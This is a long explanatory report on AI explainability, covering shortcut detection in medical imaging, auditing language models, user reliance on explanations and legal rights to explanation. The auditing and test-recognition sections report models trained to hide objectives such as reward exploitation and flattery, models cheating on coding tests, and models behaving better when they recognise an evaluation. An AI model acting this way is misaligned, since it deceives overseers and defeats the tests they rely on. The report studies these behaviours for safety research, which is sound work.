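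As the hospital became a better clue to whether a patient had pneumonia, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. A team that relied on the held-out score would have chosen the worst of the three networks for use elsewhere. The pattern is clear, although the Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

The researchers discovered this fault by testing at a third site and traced it by changing the training data. A heatmap might not have helped much, because clues to the hospital were spread across the image and no single spot would have looked suspicious. The network that identified hospitals used the metal marker that radiology staff place on the patient, but it could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

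Testing a model at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show one. Because tubes are standard treatment, a network that learned to detect them could score well at every hospital but miss the condition in an emergency patient who has not yet received one. A heatmap centred on the tube could reveal this fault, and so could a test on untreated patients if someone thought to run one.

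### When nobody suspects the shortcut

The source tag and the asthma rule are successes, and researchers are more likely to publish successes than cases where an explanation missed something. To measure how often methods succeed, researchers have to plant shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

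The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. In the normal comparison models, this happened less than 10% of the time. They then tested several kinds of heatmap and two other methods, one that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user names and one that ranks training examples by their influence on an answer.

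When an image contained a tag, the heatmaps for the faulty models generally highlighted it. But heatmaps for normal models that ignored the tag also tended to highlight it, which would cause false alarms. When an image had no tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that the model relied on tags. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The concept method gave fewer false alarms, but users could test only the concepts they thought to name.

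The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanation methods. The explanations made them less confident in the model but did not lead them to reject it. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only those using the concept method rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

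*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting even unknown shortcuts. For example, nobody had to suspect the padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found, because their program compared heatmaps from the whole dataset, including many images with the shortcut. Someone who looks at a few heatmaps of ordinary images is much less likely to notice it.

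### What a clean explanation is worth

Suppose, as in the earlier example of 1,000 detectors, that 20% rely on a shortcut, but that the check based on explanations catches only 60% of those instead of 70%. It still wrongly flags 10% of the others. The results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a shortcut | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Does not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

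An alarm raises the probability of a shortcut to 120/200, or 60%, and a clean result lowers it to 80/800, or 10%.

If engineers follow up all 200 alarms with experiments and repair the 120 real faults, only 80 of the 1,000 detectors will still have a shortcut. The other 80 alarms are false and lead to unnecessary experiments, but this is an acceptable amount of extra work if each experiment takes an afternoon.

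A clean result is weaker evidence when nobody suspects the shortcut. If the check then catches only 15% of shortcuts, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 19%. Passing an ordinary held-out test may not lower it at all, because detectors with and without the shortcut pass equally often.

A second check that catches 60% of shortcuts would lower the probability from 10% to about 5%, but only if it misses different shortcuts from the first check. A test at another airport is a good choice because it can expose shortcuts that heatmaps overlook, while heatmaps can expose shortcuts that work at every airport.

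### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

Language models pose a similar problem on a larger scale. A model might have learned to pursue high scores in training instead of being helpful, but still behave well in most conversations. Researchers use auditing games to study whether auditors could discover this. One group trains a model with a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

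In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to compare methods reliably. A team also can't repeat the audit once it knows the objective.

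In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

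With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the three best tools, it succeeded between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time. All three were black-box tools, meaning they did not need access to the model's weights or internal activity. In each, a second language model wrote many varied inputs and the agent studied the responses. The tools did, however, allow more control over the input than an ordinary chat window.

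White-box tools helped with only some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The models had also been trained not to confess to it, using either a weaker or a stronger kind of training. Among models given the weaker kind, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that learned from conversations. Among models given the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them.

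One of the easier models opposed AI regulation, and when the agent relied on conversation, it found this behaviour in only one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder identified active features related to regulation and criticism of government. This internal evidence raised the number of successes to eight, but two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, often made them report faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

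These results weaken the claim that auditors generally need access to a model's internals, but they may overstate how well black-box tools work. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily put their planted bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that revealed less would be harder to audit from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

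*Pando* (2026) tests how much a model's own explanations matter by using models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, asking the models questions worked at least as well as every white-box method. White-box methods added something only when they isolated the features that mattered to the decision, and most did not.

Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. Researchers usually plant them through brief specialised training, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results vary with the training method and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. For now, the case for giving auditors internal access rests mainly on models that can't or won't reveal what they are doing, including those that behave differently during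 tests.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A test is evidence about later behaviour only if the system would behave the same way in use. The best-known violation involved ordinary written software. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and applied the full emission controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

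More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which is black-box testing in real conditions. Someone had written the code that switched the controls, so an engineer with access to it could also have found a function that no legitimate requirement called for. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, so there is no such code to find.

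The ability to recognize tests is spreading. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. For example, the written reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a test scenario was probably fictional.

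A pass is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, even though recognition does not prove bad intentions and the model may have behaved exactly as it would anyway. If a faulty model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it passes those tests just as a sound model would, so those passes cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognised 40% of them. Only the other 1,800 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/3,000, or 0.1%, to 3/1,800, or about 0.17%. The real limit may be higher still, because the most dangerous situations are often the hardest to stage convincingly, and the model may recognise those tests more often.

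To make this correction, testers have to know which tests the model recognised, and its written reasoning shows only some of them. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests, its developer Anthropic says that the model often recognised tests or reasoned about how it would be graded, but did not always put this into words. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also indicated that when it took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, it was aware that they were wrong. Testers with only a record of those actions could not have distinguished them from honest mistakes.

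*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures on test recognition from the system card for the later Mythos 5.2. An investigator with white-box tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the model's recognition of the test to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

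A black-box test cannot supply this information, but the information can be wrong. The investigator has to interpret internal features, and the AuditBench agent often did that badly. The true figure could be lower than 43% if the investigator saw connections that weren't there, or higher if it missed some. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its safety argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

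As cheema objects, the figure also doesn't show how, or how much, recognition changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the 43% should cast slight or serious doubt on the audit.

Researchers can measure the effect from outside by telling a model that it is being tested and seeing what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried this on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a few days' work. But if Fable 5.2 behaves in real use as it did without the added sentence, a team that recorded 7% in an obvious test would underestimate its cheating by a factor of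 nearly five.

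## Whether explanations help users rely on a system appropriately

An auditor can spend days examining a system before it enters service, but a user often has only seconds or minutes to decide whether to accept an output. Designers add explanations to help users notice when an output is wrong. In most experiments, though, explanations have made people more willing to accept outputs whether or not they were right. Explanations have helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones mainly when they made the outputs easier to check.

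### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually in a questionnaire. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Suppose air traffic controllers judge whether each of 100 images shows a person on the runway. A detector advises them on every image and is right on 80 of them. Because the answer is yes or no, a controller who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer.

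| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 6 |
| All advice accepted | 72 | 82 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 | 74 |

With the explanation, the controllers accept four more pieces of correct advice but also six more pieces of incorrect advice, so they make two more mistakes overall. A designer who measured only how often they accepted advice would think the explanation had helped.

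The same change in behaviour could improve the controllers' results with a more accurate detector. The explanation raised their acceptance of right advice from 80% to 85% and of wrong advice from 40% to 70%. If the detector were right about 95 of the 100 images, these rates would raise the controllers' accuracy from 79% to about 82%. They would still catch a smaller share of the detector's errors than without the explanation, and they could reach 95% accuracy by accepting all its advice.

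*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed early evidence in favour of explanations, covering eight tasks on which they had helped people perform better. In every case, the AI would have done better still without the person. On one task, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 75%, but the AI alone reached 87%. None of the eight tasks showed complementary performance, which is when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

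Scoring reliance by outcomes can also be unfair to the user. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applicants with identical records. The AI gives the same advice about both, but one repays and the other defaults. Accepting the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no user could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the user's strategy, which is sound if the user accepts advice whenever the AI is more likely than the user to be right.

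### Readable models and unusual apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weight for each feature, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either eight features or just two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Every version gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

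In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its prices. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box. Participants in both groups would have done better, on average, by copying their model's prices.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices, and got the same result.

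The weights were a perfectly faithful explanation because the model used nothing else to turn an apartment's features into a price. The researchers suspect that participants were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the unusual mix of rooms. Two further experiments support this. When people priced every apartment before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its errors as well as those who did not. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual mix of rooms led to larger corrections and left no significant difference between the readable model and the black box.

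The researchers had used the model's weights to design an apartment that it would overprice. The weights therefore helped analysts looking for a fault but hindered users trying to price one apartment.

Participants' stated confidence in a model was also a poor indicator of how much they relied on it. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in a repeat of the experiment.

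### Explanations compared with confidence scores

To test whether explanations could produce complementary performance, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. Two asked whether a beer or book review was positive or negative, and the third used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. On the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

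One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or passages that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences, adapted from a test-preparation book or written by one of the researchers. Some groups saw an explanation for only the AI's answer. Others also saw one for its second choice, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low.

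Every group with AI support did better on average than either people or the AI alone. But no type of explanation improved performance significantly over the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, people reached 89% with the score and 88% with the score and an explanation of the AI's answer.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, the same pattern as in the controllers' table. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that participants therefore learned to rely on it less.

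Even when an expert chose the highlighted passages, participants in the beer task did not make significantly more accurate decisions than those who saw only the confidence score. However, more of them rated the AI's help as useful (70% compared with 57%).

### Mazes with a highlighted path

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. Overreliance should therefore fall when an explanation makes checking much easier.

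They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve but much easier to check with a path. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but took more work to follow, and people given the list overrelied about as much as people given no explanation.

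Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though there were only 15 of them. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The AI was simulated, so the path could not show how a model had found the exit. The path was a justification in ISO/IEC's sense, and people needed nothing more to check the answer.

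### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions about individual cases only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions can take a very long time to find but are quick to check.

Most common explanations do not allow such a check. Suppose an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words may have caused the AI's answer, but the answer is still wrong. By contrast, if an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer by reading one sentence.

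An answer can be right even when its explanation is faulty. If an AI's highlighted path through a maze goes through a wall, another path might still lead to the same exit. The user has to reject the explanation and then solve the problem from the beginning.

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its user can check its answers. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its user can always tell when it is right. The user, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the other cases unaided. Their joint accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

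Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people did as well without the explanation. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had also earlier listed one of the five, a quiz study, as not showing complementary performance.

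The account also implies that explanations cannot help much with some decisions. For example, nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. A list of the factors that influenced the prediction may reveal an unacceptable factor, but it can't show that the prediction is correct.

Fok and Weld limit their claim to advice on individual cases. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a model, or understand its abilities better over time. An air traffic controller and the engineer who maintains the detector may therefore need different explanations.

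### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. Either could still help with particular tasks, because the experiments varied widely and the average includes explanations that users could not check.

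The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The review suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, including language models, and used AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

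The newer analysis finds larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. But this finding is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The larger gains could also come from people deferring more to an AI that is usually right, as with the controllers and the 95% detector.

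In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The results varied considerably between studies.

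Two-thirds of these studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. A correlation with reported trust does not show that people made better decisions or that the systems deserved the trust. It also may not show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may judge it easier to understand.

A stronger correlation between explanations and trust would not necessarily be better. Suppose half the systems in a study are sound and half are faulty. Ideal explanations would raise trust in the sound systems and lower it in the faulty ones. If these changes were equal in size, average trust would stay the same and the correlation would be zero. Explanations that made every system look good would produce a strong positive correlation.

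### Experiments with language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so the early findings might apply to them even more strongly. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which users could not verify the model's answers. Users were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they were shown the model's written reasoning or an explanation produced afterwards. Only one format, called dual explanation, helped users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

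*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit on LSAT questions, the kind on which Bansal and colleagues had found none.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right advice | Answered correctly despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
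| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people answer correctly both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they did more than persuade people to agree with it. The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, since 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% gives this group's overall accuracy of 72.5%. People with these explanations therefore did better than the AI, while the other three groups did worse. However, they still answered incorrectly more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

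Fok and Weld's account may explain why the two studies disagree. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, whereas users in the other experiment had no way to check what they were told. But this can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions. Their explanations were very short, so they may have given readers less to check.

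Links to sources can also make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and increased appropriate reliance on correct ones. The researchers do not expect broken links or worthless sources to have these benefits. They also identified inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign of unreliability that users can notice.

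The early pattern therefore still holds for language models when users cannot check the answer, but a detailed explanation or a good source can help users who are able to check it.

### Experiments with clinicians

Professional knowledge does not reliably protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

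When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how much overreliance they would need to prevent.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller difference. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with AI support, but their confidence did not match the AI's accuracy.

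Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians rely on AI appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. According to *MDEF-AI*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, systematic reviews have found that explanations do not consistently increase trust or improve decisions.

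### Other ways to help users

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues it worked about as well. But a poorly calibrated score can mislead users. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them. Even when scores are well calibrated, users can't tell from them which high-confidence answers are wrong. Displaying probabilities also doesn't always help, as the 2026 LSAT results show.

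Users can also consult a system's track record. Fok and Weld point out that an overall record shows only whether the user or the system is usually better, so it cannot help them do better together than the better one does alone. A separate record for each type of case can help them do this. Suppose the detector is right on 95% of images in daylight and 60% at dusk, while a controller is right on 85% of both. If half the images come from each, the detector averages 77.5%, but a controller who follows it in daylight and ignores it at dusk will be right 90% of the time.

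Training could teach users when to follow such a rule, but these experiments provide little direct evidence about the effects of training. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all the participants in their main experiments practice with feedback, because people in a pilot study had behaved erratically until they became familiar with the AI. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the results don't show how much the practice helped. Practice can also mislead users, as when ten correct suggestions convinced radiologists that a system was reliable.

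Asking people to decide before they see the advice gives them a chance to notice unusual features. This may be why the readable model no longer put people at a disadvantage in the third apartment experiment. Deciding first also takes time and can make people too reluctant to change their minds. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of methods that force people to think before accepting advice, such as making them wait for it. These methods reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. Participants performed best with the methods they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction would have been a poor basis for choosing a method.

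A warning about unusual cases avoids some of this burden because it interrupts the user only when something looks odd. It worked well in the apartment experiment, where the researchers knew which cases were unusual. In a deployed system, a runtime monitor would have to identify them and would miss some.

### Paid volunteers and expert users

Most of the controlled experiments used paid participants recruited online. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and lost a few cents for a mistake. A doctor might check advice more carefully because of professional knowledge, access to the patient and responsibility for the result, and the effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that incentives matter. But a doctor may also be tired or short of time. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did,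 so their average results may not apply to experts.

Errors are also much more common in these experiments than they should be in a system fit for critical use. In the smaller mazes, the AI was wrong on six of the 30 test questions. If a deployed detector is wrong about one image in 1,000, a controller who checks 30 images per shift will see an error about once every 33 shifts. People who have seen only correct advice for weeks may stop reading explanations. Months of explanations might also teach an expert where a system tends to fail. A 20-minute experiment can't test either possibility.

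Researchers could answer these questions by randomly assigning explanations to professionals in their ordinary work. At an error rate of one in 1,000, they would need about 100,000 decisions to observe how people respond to 100 mistakes.

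## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

People who apply for loans, jobs or benefits rarely choose the system that assesses them, and they can learn little about their own case from a test report. Suppose a lender's model decides correctly for 95% of 10,000 applicants. The other 500 get a wrong decision, and a refused applicant can't tell from the overall accuracy whether they are one of the 500. Raising accuracy to 99% would still leave 100 people with wrong decisions.

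An accurate model can still treat someone unacceptably. It might predict loan defaults well by using a factor that the law forbids. Applicants can hardly object to that factor if they don't know the model used it.

Contestability means that a person can challenge a decision, for example by showing that a factor is unlawful or that a record is wrong, such as a missed payment that was actually made. Recourse means that a person can get a different decision by changing their own situation. Someone refused credit because of a large, correctly recorded debt may have nothing to contest, but can pay off the debt and apply again.

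### A loan refused by ten points

Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows:

score = 2 × income − 4 × card debt + 5 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

Annual income and card debt are in thousands of dollars, and the lender approves scores of 70 or more. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $5,000, has lived at the same address for two years and has one missed payment on file. The score is 80 − 20 + 10 − 10 = 60, so the lender refuses the loan.

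A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this way of explaining automated decisions in 2017 because it doesn't require revealing how the system works internally. For example, if an applicant needs ten more points and any of four changes would supply them, each change provides a different counterfactual explanation.

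| Smallest change to one input | New value | Can the applicant make the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $5,000 more | $45,000 | perhaps, with a new job |
| Owe $2,500 less | $2,500 | yes, with enough savings |
| Stay two more years at the address | 4 years | only by waiting |
| Have no missed payment | 0 | no, unless the record is wrong |

All four explanations are true, and so are many mixtures. Earning $3,000 more and owing $1,000 less, for instance, would add 6 + 4 points. To choose among them, a program can look for the new values x′ that minimise

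Σ cⱼ × |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|, provided that score(x′) ≥ 70

Here xⱼ is the current value of input j, and cⱼ is the effort needed to change it by one unit. If earning an extra $1,000 takes the applicant as much effort as paying off $1,000 of debt, the debt change takes less total effort, 2.5 against 5. If paying off debt is three times as hard, the debt change takes 7.5, and the program recommends earning more.

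The scoring rule does not determine these costs. They depend on the applicant's circumstances, which the lender may not know, and on whose convenience matters, so choosing an explanation is partly a value judgement.

The choice can also favour recourse over contestability. A program that suggests only changes people can make would leave out the missed payment, because nobody can change the past. But if the missed payment was really someone else's, that is the fact the applicant most needs to know.

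An applicant can follow good advice and still be refused. If the job that pays $5,000 more is in another city, the applicant gains ten points for income, loses the ten points for the old address, and still scores 60. Or the applicant might pay off $2,500 and reach 70, but the lender has since raised the threshold to 75. A counterfactual explanation describes the decision already made, so it guarantees recourse only if the lender promises to honour it.

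Anyone who can run a learned model can search for counterfactuals by changing its inputs and check them by running it again, without analyzing its internals. But a counterfactual does not show why length of residence affects the score, or whether it should.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information even indicated that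 her credit standing was very good.

In February 2025, the Court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

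The Court based this right mainly on the grounds that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it effectively only if they understand the reasons for it. The words "actually applied" also mean that the company must give the actual reasons for the decision, not just a plausible justification.

The Vienna court had also asked how the woman could check what the company told her. Its expert had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person therefore gets an explanation they can follow, and the authority or court can check whether it is true.

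The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interprets this broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated*).

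Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the article applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. An affected person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain from the organisation using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

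Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR right overshadows it, which may limit its practical effect. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not specify how detailed the "main elements" must be, so a bank might claim to comply without giving a counterfactual.

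It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July did not explicitly postpone Article 86. But it did postpone until December 2027 the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

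American lenders have to give reasons whether or not they use AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its relevance to credit is not obvious. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without indicating that two years was too short or that four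 would have been enough. Such a reason can help an applicant contest a decision, but it helps less with recourse than a counterfactual would.

The interpretation allows several ways to select the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented averages for the loan example, the two methods select different reasons.

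| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
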